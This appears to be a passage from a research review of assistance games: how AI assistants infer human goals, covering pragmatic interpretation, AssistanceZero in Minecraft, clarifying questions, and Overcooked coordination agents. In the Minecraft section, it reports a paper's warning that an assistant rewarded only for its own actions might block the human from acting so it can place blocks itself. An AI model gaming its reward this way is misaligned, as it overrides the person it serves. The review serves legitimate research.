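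α_σ(s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ max_aᴴ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴬ) α_v(aᴴ)(s′, θ)

Calculating the human's maximizing choice directly cuts the time and memory for each step by a factor of |Aᴴ|^|Θ|. In a kitchen with two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 394 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds. The standard method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one solved the problem with six recipes in 0.31 seconds.

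If the human is not perfectly rational, the calculation averages over her likely actions instead of taking the maximum. This works for any known rule for how she chooses actions, as long as the rule depends on her Q-values. Because those Q-values still take the assistant's future responses into account, she is still teaching even when she makes mistakes.

### The inference ceiling

Even with this saving, the calculation is usually too slow to run while a person waits. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify games in which a short chain of reasoning gives the exact answer. The chain has four levels:

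- H0 is a human who acts as if alone.
- R1 is a literal assistant, which assumes that the human is H0.
- H2 is a human who expects the assistant to be R1 and chooses her actions accordingly.
- R3 is a pragmatic assistant, which assumes that the human is H2.

Their example is a building game with four blocks. The human places the first block and the assistant puts the second on top of it. Each then places one more. The human wants either an L, which needs one more block at the side and one on top, or a wide shape, which needs both at the side. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

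If H0 wants the wide shape, her only good move is to the side. If she wants the L, the side and the top are equally good, because she would have to fill both places anyway, so she picks each half the time. Let b be the assistant's prior probability that she wants the wide shape. When a perfectly rational H0 puts a block at the side, R1's belief in the wide shape becomes

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

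This is the inference ceiling, which lets a prior of 0.25 rise only to 0.4. R1 needs a probability above 0.5 to build the wide shape, so it puts the last block on top and completes the L. If the human puts her block on top instead, R1 becomes certain that she wants the L and completes it with a block at the side. Whenever b is below 1/3, no move gets her the wide shape.

Assuming a more rational human doesn't help, because even a perfectly rational H0 who wants the L puts her block at the side half the time. The same ambiguity arises with any number of goals when the observed action is optimal for more than one. Lazarski attributes this limit to the assumption that the human acts in isolation while the robot passively observes (*One Step to Alignment*, 2026).

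### How pragmatic interpretation removes the ceiling

H2 chooses her move by predicting what R1 will do next. In this part of the calculation R1 is slightly unreliable and follows the Boltzmann formula too. With b = 0.25 and a β of 1 for R1, her options are worth the following:

| Human's move | Chance that R1 then plays side | Points if she wants the wide shape | Points if she wants the L |
|---|---|---|---|
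| Side | 40% | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Top | 88% | −0.24 | 1.76 |

H2 should play side if she wants the wide shape and top if she wants the L. Both moves were equally good for an H0 who wanted the L, but top is better for an H2 who wants it because it makes R1 more likely to finish the L correctly. R3 knows this, so when it sees a block at the side, it becomes more confident that she wants the wide shape. If she is perfectly rational, it becomes certain. If her β is 5, its belief rises from 0.25 to about 0.85, which is more than enough for it to act.

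R1's unreliability is essential here. If R1 always took its best option, it would build the L whatever the human did. Both of her moves would earn 2 points if she wanted the L and 0 if she wanted the wide shape, so she would have no reason to prefer either, and R3 could learn nothing from her choice. If R1 is almost perfectly reliable, with a β of 20, the two moves differ by less than a thousandth of a point, whichever shape she wants. Only an extraordinarily careful person would act on that difference. The theorem assumes that her β grows fast enough to make up for this, which is a reasonable mathematical assumption but not a realistic description of someone stacking blocks. A real person might still use the same code because it seems natural.

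One step is enough under two conditions. First, no action can be H2's best choice for two different goals, so H2's action reveals the goal. Second, after that action, the pair must still be able to earn as much as if the assistant had known the goal from the start. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such games action-separable. They prove that in these games H2 and a perfectly rational R3 play optimally, so further levels of reasoning add nothing. Their algorithm checks both conditions and finds the code in time proportional to |Θ|·|Aᴴ|·|Aᴬ|.

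In Malik and colleagues' kitchen example, the human can signal which meal she wants without delaying it. She prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would waste a turn if she were alone. But a sandwich takes only three units of food, and two cooks can prepare four in two turns, so they still finish in two turns if she skips one.

The first condition rules out any game with more goals than human actions. The paperclip game fails both conditions because it has three human actions for infinitely many values of θ, and because a human with θ = 0.49 gives up 0.02 in reward to send the better signal. When several goals share an action, one step can only narrow down the possible goals, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave the longer procedure needed in such cases to future work.

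### When the human is not teaching

Milli and Dragan argue that a literal assistant is safer when nobody knows whether the human is teaching. They prove a ranking that holds in every game with a shared reward. Writing U(human, assistant) for the pair's expected reward,

U(teaching, pragmatic) ≥ U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(alone, literal) ≥ U(alone, pragmatic)

The first and last inequalities hold because each assistant is the best response to the kind of human it assumes. The middle one holds because, by definition, teaching a literal assistant does at least as well as acting as if alone. So wrongly assuming that someone is teaching is worse than wrongly assuming that she is not.

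In the block game with b = 0.25, the four values are 2, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.25. The pragmatic assistant loses points when someone who wants the L puts a block at the side without meaning anything by it, because the assistant then builds the wide shape. This error lowers its reward compared with a literal assistant only when b is below 1/3, which is also where pragmatic interpretation was supposed to help. At b = 0.25, the pragmatic assistant does better on average if more than a third of people teach, but at b = 0.01 that threshold rises to about 98%.

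Milli and Dragan also tested both assistants on the coloured-grid data from 2016. The literal assistant identified the safe colours slightly more often even when people were trying to teach, although the difference was not statistically significant. The pragmatic assistant did better with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, so the participants must have taught differently from the model. About 30% of those asked to teach fitted the model of someone acting alone better than the model of a teacher. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell to 90% but was still higher than the literal assistant's, so the mixture explains only part of the result.

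A more accurate model of teachers might not help either, because predicting what people do and inferring what they want are different tasks. Suppose only people who want the wide shape ever make a certain move. A model that badly underestimates how often they make that move will predict their behaviour poorly, but it will still identify their goal whenever they make it. Milli and Dragan suggest making assistants easier to teach, which might mean making them simpler.

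Other evidence is more favourable to pragmatic assistants. Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with two virtual robots, after hearing that the pragmatic one expected them to teach and the other would only observe. The pragmatic robot did no better with two, three or four recipes, but much better with five, and 10 of the 12 people preferred it. Many said they had behaved much the same with both robots, which suggests that people may teach without being asked. But the sample was small, and 10 of the 12 had technical backgrounds. In the group's simulations, pairs cooked the right recipe more than 90% of the time when the human taught. When the human did not teach, pairs succeeded about 70% of the time if she was rational and 40% if she was not.

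Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic assistant gives the human more control because it responds more to what she does, no matter how accurate its model of her is. This holds in the block game, where she can get either shape with R3 by choosing the right move, but only the L with R1 and a low prior.

This reply is consistent with the ranking. Milli and Dragan ask how well the pair does given how people actually behave, while Lazarski and Fernández Fisac ask what a person could achieve if she knew how the assistant would interpret her. The second question matters more for someone who uses the same assistant every day, since she may learn how it interprets her. For a first-time user, the literal assistant may well be better. The 2026 paper doesn't show how quickly people learn an assistant's interpretations, because its tests use mathematical models of the human.

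### Goals missing from the list

A pragmatic assistant may infer a goal quickly, but it still chooses from the goals its designer listed. Suppose the human in the block game wants only a three-block corner, which she completes by putting her block at the side. R3 becomes certain that she wants the wide shape and adds a fourth block. R1 also adds a fourth block, but in a different place and with less confidence.

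In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) describe a general problem with such methods, which assume that one of their hypotheses is correct without checking. In their example, a person pushes a robot arm away from her body. The arm's list of features includes its distance from the table but not its distance from people. The push happens to lower the arm a little, so the robot learns to stay close to the table. Bobu and colleagues have the robot check whether the push was an efficient way to change a feature it knows about. Someone who wanted the arm lower would have pushed straight down, so a mostly sideways push probably meant something else, and the robot learns little from it. This avoids the wrong lesson, but the robot still has no feature for distance from people.

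*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) describes a system that can extend its list of possible goals. After each round of conversation, a language model proposes new goals the user might have, and the system drops goals that no longer seem likely. But the proposals come from the conversation, so a conversation about blocks will probably add more shapes to the list and is unlikely to add anything about the user's attitude to risk or honesty.

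## What have trained assistants learned about the people they help?

When there are only four recipes or two shapes to consider, a computer can calculate exactly how an assistant should interpret each action. Most useful tasks have far too many possible goals for that, so researchers train neural networks on many examples to approximate the inference. Several groups have also tested their trained assistants with real people. Like the tea-and-coffee assistant, each could learn only those things about a person that its designers had included in θ.

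### Lemons or plums

Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained two neural networks together, an assistant and a principal that stood in for the human and knew the goal. In most of their experiments, the two moved around a 5-by-5 grid with ten objects of two kinds, and had ten steps to collect as many objects of the target kind as they could. Both players gained a point for each right object and lost a point for each wrong one. θ was the kind of object to collect, so it had only two possible values.

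The assistant saw no reward during a game, so it had to infer the goal from the principal's movements. Pairs scored more when the principal revealed the goal and the assistant noticed, so training favoured this behaviour, and the networks learned to communicate without being programmed to. In one version, each move by the principal reduced the score by 0.4 points. The principal then left most of the work to the assistant, which could infer the goal from a single move or from the principal staying still. The pair scored 3.6 points on average, of which the assistant earned 3.2. A principal working alone scored 1.2, and a pair whose assistant could see the goal scored 4.0.

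An assistant trained by Woodward and colleagues also learned to do something close to asking a question. They restricted each player's view to the neighbouring squares, placed a single object in a small L-shaped grid, and showed the assistant the goal in half of the games. The principal could not observe which games these were and lost 0.1 points for moving, so it had little incentive to reveal the goal unprompted. When the assistant was uncertain whether the object was worth collecting, it moved into the principal's view. The principal moved until it saw the object, then took one more step towards it only if the object was worth collecting.

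Ten people then took the principal's place in a game with lemons and plums. Each played 20 games with an assistant and 20 alone. They averaged 4.2 points with the assistant and 3.8 without it, while the assistants averaged 4.6 with the networks they had trained with. In 12% of the games with people, the assistant collected the wrong fruit throughout. Excluding those games, the average with people was 4.7, so the assistants coordinated well with people once they had the right goal.

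Woodward and colleagues attribute the assistants' difficulty in reading people to habits that each pair of networks developed in training. In one experiment, the two networks tended to start every game in the same direction, but the direction differed between training runs. Like the players in the lava game, the networks had settled on codes that a newcomer could not know. Woodward and colleagues suggest training each assistant with many different partners.

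Even an assistant that never collected the wrong fruit would have learned very little about these ten people. The game set the target fruit, so a participant who hated plums would still have collected them when they were the target.

### A house in Minecraft

The game in *AssistanceZero* has far more possible goals. A human and an assistant build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game about building with cubic blocks. The world has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, and each is either empty or holds one of nine types of block. The goal, θ, is a blueprint of the contents of every position, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints. An action earns a point if it brings the building closer to the blueprint and loses a point if it takes the building further away. The human can see the blueprint, but the assistant can observe only the human's actions.

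The blueprints came from a dataset of Minecraft houses made by people who were asked to build any house they liked. The researchers kept some of these houses for testing. Because real houses have floors, walls and roofs, a few blocks reveal a lot about the rest. Some help requires hardly any information. For example, the assistant can dig out the foundations once the human has outlined them, but it has little chance of guessing the final decorations.

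The researchers first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that makes a network more likely to repeat actions that led to more reward. They trained the assistant to respond to a fixed model of the human, but it gave no help. The reward was a poor measure of the assistant's performance because it also depended on what the human did, and even a sensible guess about a block often turned out to be wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern in the rewards was that placing and breaking blocks usually lost points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing.

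The assistant built 7% of the house when it was rewarded only for its own actions, with an extra incentive to place correct blocks. But this removes the shared reward that defines an assistance game. The paper warns that such an assistant might earn more reward by preventing the human from acting, so that it could place the blocks itself.

### Four predictions and a search

The researchers' own algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible continuations of a game. AlphaZero can search because it knows the rules, so it can work out what position each move leads to and who has won. The Minecraft assistant does not know what the human will do next or how much reward an action will earn, since both depend on θ. It therefore needs a network that predicts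 them. The network takes in everything that has happened in the game and has four outputs, or heads:

- The policy head suggests actions for the assistant.
- The value head estimates the total reward still to come.
- The reward-parameter head gives, for each position in the world, the probability that the blueprint has each type of block there.
- The human-action head predicts the human's next action.

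To choose an action, the assistant simulates many possible futures. At each simulated step it picks a promising action of its own, draws a human action from the predictions, and works out the new state of the building. It scores the step by averaging the reward over its belief about the blueprint:

R̂(h, aᴴ, aᴬ) = Σ_θ R(s, aᴴ, aᴬ; θ) p̂(θ | h′)

Here h is the history before the step, h′ is the history after it, and p̂ is the network's estimate of the probability of each θ. When a simulation reaches a situation new to the search, the value head estimates the remaining reward, and the search uses this estimate to update its scores for the actions that led there. After each round of games, training moves the policy head's output towards the search's choices, and the other heads' outputs towards what happened in the games.

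Suppose the assistant assigns a probability of 0.7 that the blueprint has a stone block at some empty position. Placing one there earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. If the probability were 0.4, it would lose 0.2 points on average, so the assistant would do better to wait for more evidence. It therefore doesn't need a separate rule against guessing when it is too unsure of the blueprint.

Working with a human model that imitated real players, the assistant built 27% of the house, and the model's actions fell from 200 to 158. The assistant did just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training and let the policy head choose every action, so by then it no longer needed its explicit prediction of the blueprint. But in a separate test, an assistant whose network could not remember earlier steps was no help.

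### Choosing a human to train with

These results depend on the model of the human. An assistant trained with an unrealistic partner may fail with real people, as Woodward and colleagues' assistants sometimes did. The researchers therefore compared eight human models. They trained two by reinforcement learning to build houses efficiently, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. The PPO version approximates the Boltzmann-rational human. Three more models imitated recordings of five people building houses in 18 sessions, half of which included a human helper. The last three used piKL, a method that combines imitation with search to find actions that earn reward and that a person would plausibly take.

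The table compares the two reward-based models with the versions of the other models that were trained on all 18 sessions. Prediction error is cross-entropy on the actions of people building alone, so lower is better.

| Human model | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with search | 1.98 | 75% |
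| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward-based models built much faster than people and predicted people's actions badly. Assistants trained with them did worst when paired with other human models, which is evidence against relying on Boltzmann rationality in a task this complex. The pure imitation models predicted people best, but their small errors accumulated and they built too slowly. The researchers chose imitation with search, which was slightly worse at prediction but generally produced the best assistants. This fits Milli and Dragan's point that the model that best predicts people need not be the best for helping them.

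With the chosen model, the assistant built about 26% of the house, and the human's actions fell from 245 to 179. The pair completed 92.6% of the house, compared with 90.0% for the human model alone. The researchers compared this assistant with another that they trained to predict human builders and then fine-tuned to imitate a human helper, much as companies do in the early stages of training a chatbot. That assistant built only 3% of the house and saved the human about four actions. The researchers did not test RLHF, which would have been hard to adapt to a game in which two players act at once.

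### Sixteen assigned houses

Sixteen people then tried the assistants, each building the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned imitator, with the AssistanceZero assistant, and with an experienced human player, in an order that varied between participants. They rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, the imitator's 1.7 and the human player's 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. Participants were impressed by how it responded to corrections. If it built the walls too high and someone broke one or two of the extra blocks, it would break the rest.

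The researchers gave each participant a house drawn at random from the test set and displayed it in the game as a translucent blueprint. The assistant therefore inferred a blueprint the researchers had supplied, not what the participant would have chosen to build.

Houses were assigned at random, so a participant's blueprint g is independent of her general preferences w, including her taste in houses: P(w | g) = P(w). An assistant that works out every block of g therefore learns nothing about w from it. How she builds might still reveal something about her, such as whether she is careful or impatient, and the network may pick up on this when it predicts her next action, but θ does not represent it.

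The assistant did start each new game with some knowledge of people in general. It had trained on houses that many people designed freely, so it had learned what such houses tend to look like. This knowledge of shared tastes is useful, but it came from the dataset rather than from the person the assistant was helping.

If the participants had designed their own houses, the goals would have been their own. But success would have been harder to measure, because there would have been no fixed blueprint to count correct blocks against, and people may change their minds as they build.

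### When is a question worth asking?

In Minecraft, the human can communicate only by building. An assistant that uses language can ask what she wants, but each question takes up her time. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) defines a conversational assistance game for this problem. θ is the user's intent, written in ordinary language. The user's first request leaves part of that intent unstated, and the assistant can either ask a question or act. The shared reward is the value of the result to the user, minus a penalty for the messages she has to read and write.

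Some assistants decide whether to ask a question by using the value of information, an idea from decision theory. The assistant compares the reward it expects from acting now with the reward it expects if it acts after getting an answer. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. Its assistant did at least as well as methods that ask until their confidence passes a carefully tuned threshold, and it didn't need tuning for each task.

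In the first example, the assistant is 88% sure that the tea drinker wants tea after seeing her fill the kettle. The right drink is worth 2 and the wrong one is worth 0, so making tea at once is worth 0.88 × 2 = 1.76 on average. If the assistant asks first, it always makes the right drink, which is worth 2. Asking is therefore better only if being asked reduces the value to her by less than 0.24.

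The answer changes if she can send back the wrong drink and get the right one. Suppose complaining reduces her reward by d. Acting at once then gives an expected reward of 2 − 0.12d, because she has to complain 12% of the time. The assistant should ask only if a question reduces her reward by less than 0.12d, or about an eighth as much as a complaint does. For someone who doesn't mind correcting mistakes, the assistant should usually make the tea without asking.

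This rule also limits what the assistant learns about her. A question has no value if the answer would not change what the assistant does next, however much it would reveal. If there is only one box of tea in the house, asking whether she cares about fair trade is worthless. Some other methods choose the question that most reduces uncertainty about the user's intent, so an assistant using them may keep asking after the answers have stopped affecting what it does. An assistant that follows the value-of-information rule avoids bothering her with such questions but, like the processor designer in Hadfield-Menell's interview, it has no reason to learn preferences it cannot act on.

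Exact calculation is impossible when θ can be any sentence, so Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use a language model to approximate it. In one of their tests, the model proposes five possible intents and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then proposes five questions, simulates how a user with each intent would answer, and estimates how good the assistant's response would be afterwards. It looks only one question ahead.

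That test used a dataset of 2,000 ambiguous queries, each with several possible meanings. With a small language model, answering immediately scored 0.49 out of 1, and the value-of-information assistant reached 0.55 after an average of 5.6 questions. The improvement was modest, but even a version that was given the correct answer and only had to rephrase it scored just 0.62. A version designed only to reduce uncertainty asked up to nine questions and never reached 0.54. A simpler method that chose among 20 sampled responses scored 0.56 but needed considerably more computation.

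The advantage was clearer when users could correct wrong answers. The value-of-information assistant scored 0.57 with an average of 3.6 questions and corrections, while the uncertainty-reducing version scored 0.58 with 6.9. Giving a general reasoning model more time to think did not have the same effect. The model mostly asked fewer questions, apparently because it spent the extra effort composing its answer.

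### Cooking for someone who avoids dairy

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' other test comes closer to general preferences. In ADAPT, a simulated household benchmark, the assistant prepares meals for users with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. Here θ is a set of preferences, many of which could apply to several meals. The assistant satisfied 59% of the preferences of users whose profiles were among its examples, and 56% for new users. An earlier assistant fine-tuned for this benchmark satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

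Without example profiles, the figures were 51.5% and 49.5%. The examples therefore helped almost as much with new users as with those they described, which suggests that the assistant benefited mainly from patterns that many of the profiles shared. That is a form of learning about a population, but this population consisted of language models playing characters with written lists of preferences. Real people don't have a complete list of what they want, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues leave tests with real users to future work.

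*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* allows for users who work out what they want as they talk. A shopper may start by asking for cake ingredients, then say that the cake should be vanilla and serve 12, and later add that it must contain no dairy. The system's changing list of goals replaces the single θ, and the reward is the number of current goals that the system satisfies. It removes goals once the right items are in the basket. This works well for the cake, but the dairy preference may also matter later. It should still apply next week if the shopper herself is allergic, but probably not if she was avoiding dairy for an allergic guest. A conversation about the cake may never reveal which of them has the allergy.

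Much of what an assistant needs to find out is about the world rather than the user. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 19,022 steps from a benchmark in which simulated customers ask for help with shop orders and airline bookings. In 89% of cases, the missing information was about the world, such as whether a ticket could be changed. In the other 11%, it was about the customer. If a customer asks for a later flight, only they can say how much later, but the assistant can look up the ticket number.

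Li and colleagues' system predicts the next action under each of several interpretations of the request. If the interpretations lead to different actions, it asks the customer. If the right action is unclear even under a single interpretation, it checks the records. The system completed 28% of tasks on average, more than any earlier method they tested. Training rewarded it for asking questions that made the customer's goal in the present task easier to identify. An assistant could improve a great deal on tasks like these by getting better at looking things up, without learning anything more about its customers.

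### Learning to explain what people do

The assistant in *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) again learns from behaviour alone. It watches someone do a household task and tries to help before being asked. Such assistants are usually trained on many examples of behaviour labelled with the person's true goal, but these labels are expensive and often unreliable. Zhang and colleagues instead reward a language model for proposing goals that explain what the person did.

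The model lists several possible goals gᵢ and gives each a probability qᵢ. Its reward is

Σᵢ qᵢ log[P(actions | gᵢ) P(gᵢ)] − Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ

The first sum is higher when the model puts its probability on plausible goals that make the observed actions likely. The second term adds the entropy of the probabilities, which is higher when they are more spread out. For a fixed list of goals, the total is highest when the probabilities follow Bayes' rule. In the tea example, the total is −0.69 when the model gives tea a probability of 0.88, −0.82 when it gives tea a probability of 1, and −1.13 when it gives both drinks equal probability. The model can therefore learn to make Bayesian inferences without anyone telling it what the person wanted.

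Without P(gᵢ), the term for how plausible a goal is, a model can explain almost any action by inferring that the person wants to move every object in the house. To prevent this, another language model scores how plausible each goal is, giving a low score, for example, to putting an apple in the dishwasher.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in two simulated environments. In a grid, θ was the pair of coloured objects the human wanted to put together. With eight objects, there were 28 possible pairs. In the household, θ specified one of five types of task (setting the table, filling the dishwasher, filling the fridge, preparing food or watching TV), along with the objects to move and where to put them. The assistant knew the five types in advance.

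Their best models sped up the human by 24.5% in the grid and 19.1% in the household. In the grid, the general-purpose models GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash gave no speedup, because their guesses kept changing and the helper kept turning around. Newer models may be steadier. In the household, Gemini-3-Flash came close to the trained model, with a 17.7% speedup. When the trained model had to name a single goal instead of keeping several hypotheses, its household speedup fell to 10.3%.

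Twelve people then played the human in the household simulation. The trained assistant sped them up by 19.7%, so they finished in about a sixth less time. The same language model without the training sped them up by only 2.6%. Gemini-3-Flash did slightly better than the trained assistant, at 23.4%, but the difference was not statistically significant. As in the Minecraft study, the participants carried out tasks from the researchers' test set, so someone who set the table did so because it was one of her four tasks, whether or not she ever sets a table at home.

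### Large sets and broad sets

Here, a set of possible goals is large if it has many members, and broad if its members differ in what the person would want in other tasks. The set of Minecraft blueprints is large but not broad. Picking out one of 10⁴⁰⁰ equally likely blueprints takes about 1,330 yes-or-no answers, but all of that information is about which block goes where.

A set with only two members can be broader than a set of Minecraft blueprints. Suppose one member describes people who would pay more for things that last, and the other people who wouldn't. Knowing which of them fits the woman who buys cheap coffee beans would help an assistant choose her a kettle, roof tiles or winter boots, whereas knowing which blueprint she had been given would not.

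The household goals in MindZero are similarly narrow, since they differ only in the type of task, the objects and where to put them. ADAPT's preferences all concern meals, but they are broader, because someone who wants non-dairy milk in her porridge probably wants it in her pancakes too. A conversational assistance game can in principle cover anything people can express in language. In practice, the assistant considers a few possible intents at a time, which a language model suggests to explain the current request.

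*AssistanceZero* ends by proposing to train chatbots the same way, with a large collection of written task descriptions as Θ and a language model playing the human. This would cover many more kinds of task than building houses, but each θ would still describe a single task. An assistant could therefore learn to help with thousands of tasks without representing what one person wants across all of them.

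A designer could add general preferences to each θ, alongside the task goal. The assistant could then form a belief about those preferences, but the belief would not change unless they affected the person's behaviour in the task.

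## Can an assistant adapt to a person without inferring their reward?

An assistant can adapt well to a person without forming any belief about what that person wants. For example, two strangers carrying a sofa downstairs soon adjust to each other's pace and grip. Both wanted the sofa at the bottom from the start, and neither learns whether the other likes the sofa.

An assistant that adapts to someone may not have worked out their preferences. It may be reacting to their habits as they both pursue a goal they already know. It may have trained with so many partners that it can tell what sort of partner it has. Or it may be giving the person more control over what happens next, whatever they want.

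### Twenty points for a bowl of soup

Much of the evidence comes from a simplified version of the video game Overcooked that Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two players share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup they serve earns both players 20 points.

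The researchers first trained agents by self-play, in which each agent learns by playing with copies of itself. These agents coordinated very well with their copies but poorly with people. In one kitchen, the agent used only the top pot, and waited for soup from it while the person filled the other one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agent kept going around in one direction, repeatedly colliding with people until they gave way.

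Carroll and colleagues trained another agent alongside a program that imitated recordings of human players. This agent used both pots, and when it carried onions round the ring it tended to adapt to the person's choice of route. Sixty people then played in five kitchens, each person with one type of agent. The agent trained alongside the imitation program scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about as high as the best of them in the other two.

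The agent adapted without learning what its partner valued, because the game fixes the reward and the agent trains on it. In the terms of an assistance game, Θ has a single member, whose probability stays 1 whatever the human does. Partners differ only in their policies. The agent had no memory and chose each move from the current state of the kitchen, which is enough to follow someone already heading clockwise.

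Carroll and colleagues also considered a more modest explanation, that the erratic imitation program simply led the agent into a wider range of situations during training. They thought this unlikely, partly because agents trained with a whole population of partners had the same problems as the self-play agents. But Gessler, Dizdarevic and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, later found evidence for it when they traced failures with new partners largely to states that agents had never encountered in self-play. Some of what looks like adaptation to a person may therefore be the ability to cope with unfamiliar situations.

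### Unfamiliar kitchens and unfamiliar cooks

The 2019 researchers used a separate agent for each kitchen but wanted to try training a single agent on arbitrary kitchens. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues did this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), using a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens. Each agent played with a copy of itself in a stream of new kitchens. The researchers then tested agents with unfamiliar AI partners in 100 unseen kitchens. Agents trained in a single kitchen by two methods designed for new partners scored zero in all 100, while agents trained across many kitchens still delivered soup. The single-kitchen agents had apparently learned sequences such as going to the third square from the left and using whatever is there, which are useless once someone moves the pot.

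Eighty people also played with the agents in two kitchens that were new to the cross-kitchen agents. The highest-scoring agent had trained in those same kitchens using E3T, a method that pairs the agent with a partly random partner. But people rated the cross-kitchen agents as more adaptive and less frustrating, and collided with them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that these agents had learned a general norm of keeping out of the way. An agent can follow that norm without knowing anything about its partner.

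Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) set a harder test in *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*. They trained agents in kitchens that a generator built from scratch, then paired them with partners of low, medium and high skill in the five standard kitchens, and with copies of themselves in several dozen other layouts. A pair counted as solving a kitchen if it delivered at least two soups. Only one combination of kitchen generator and neural network had even partial success.

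Ruhdorfer and colleagues object that the earlier test was easier because Jha and colleagues had trained their agents on variations of the standard kitchens. The objection is fair, because although Jha and colleagues kept the exact test kitchens out of training, their generator reused those kitchens' wall plans. But Ruhdorfer and colleagues' generators sometimes produced kitchens in which nobody could make soup, which may have wasted some of the training. The 2025 paper *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* gives a more encouraging result. Its agents trained on 6,000 generated kitchens and outscored rival methods in five unseen ones, though with a program standing in for the human.

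Designers can vary the partners too. In *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* (2025), Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues make training partners by mixing the agent's own policy with random behaviour:

π_partner = ε π_random + (1 − ε) π_agent

They draw ε at random between 0 and 1, and sometimes make the random part favour certain actions, such as standing still. The agent then trains with the partners that give it the most variable scores, because it learns little from a partner with whom it always fails or always succeeds. With unseen partners in the standard kitchens, these agents averaged 94.4 points, compared with 76.8 for E3T and 40.4 for self-play. Their training partners were clumsy to different degrees and in different ways, but none had any preferences to infer.

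Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied both partners and kitchens. They trained several self-play agents across many generated kitchens, and saved copies from early, middle and late in training to get partners of different skill. They then trained a new agent with these partners across the same range of kitchens. Unlike the 2019 agent, it had a memory, and it also had to predict the next state of the game, which requires some idea of what the partner will do. It outscored the cross-kitchen agents in 100 unseen kitchens with new AI partners. When 73 people played one game with each of six agents, it earned the most points and the highest ratings for adapting to them. The test kitchens were new to the agent, but the study used the same kind of generator as Jha and colleagues, so Ruhdorfer and colleagues' objection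 applies here too.

All of these Overcooked agents learn to maximise the same kind of average:

E[Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, aₜ′)]

Here aₜ is the agent's action and aₜ′ is the partner's. The average covers different partners, kitchens or both, but R is the same throughout. Better scores on these tests therefore show that an agent can work with a wider range of cooks or kitchens, but they can't show that it has learned what any of those cooks cares about.

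### What a trained memory records

An agent with a memory can learn something about its partner during a game. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from their agent's memory whether the partner came from early, middle or late in training. The classifier did better than chance and improved as each game went on. When they applied it to games with people, the players it classed as most skilled also reported the most experience with Overcooked, on average.

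The agent appears to act on this information. In one situation, it is holding an onion, the top pot needs one more and the nearer right-hand pot needs two. With a skilled partner, it usually puts its onion in the nearer pot and leaves the partner to bring the last one. With an unskilled partner, it tends to go to the top pot, so that at least one soup starts cooking. In a way, the agent understands its partner, but Zhang and colleagues report that its memory captures the partner's broad skill and not their specific intentions.

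Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, found that an agent with a memory can learn how fast its partner works when it is trained on the score alone. The partners worked at different speeds on two jobs, preparing ingredients and serving soup, and the agent could decide which job its partner did. After training, a simple classifier could recover the partner's speeds from the agent's memory. This worked much less well for an agent that had trained with the same variety of partners but couldn't assign them jobs. That agent's memory held even less information about its partners' speeds than the memory of an agent trained with only one partner.

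So the agent tends to learn to remember whatever helps it score. In these kitchens, that includes how fast someone serves soup but not whether they like it.

Some tasks come closer to requiring an agent to infer goals. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) added a kitchen with several ingredients, where an agent that misreads its partner's plan can ruin the dish. The agent has to work out what its partner is currently making, although the game's rules still set what each dish is worth.

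In *Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Newman, Paxton and colleagues (2024) study a task in which the person's preference defines success. The person hands the assistant an object to put away and corrects the assistant if it chooses the wrong place. After one correction, the assistant might learn that blue objects go on the bottom shelf. Newman and colleagues warn that training with a population of partners, which works for general collaboration, may not be enough for this kind of task. Their tests used simulated people.

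### Helping by opening doors

Another approach avoids inference on purpose. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed that an assistant could increase a person's ability to affect their surroundings, known as empowerment, without working out the person's goal. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, developed a version that works in larger environments. Their assistant maximises

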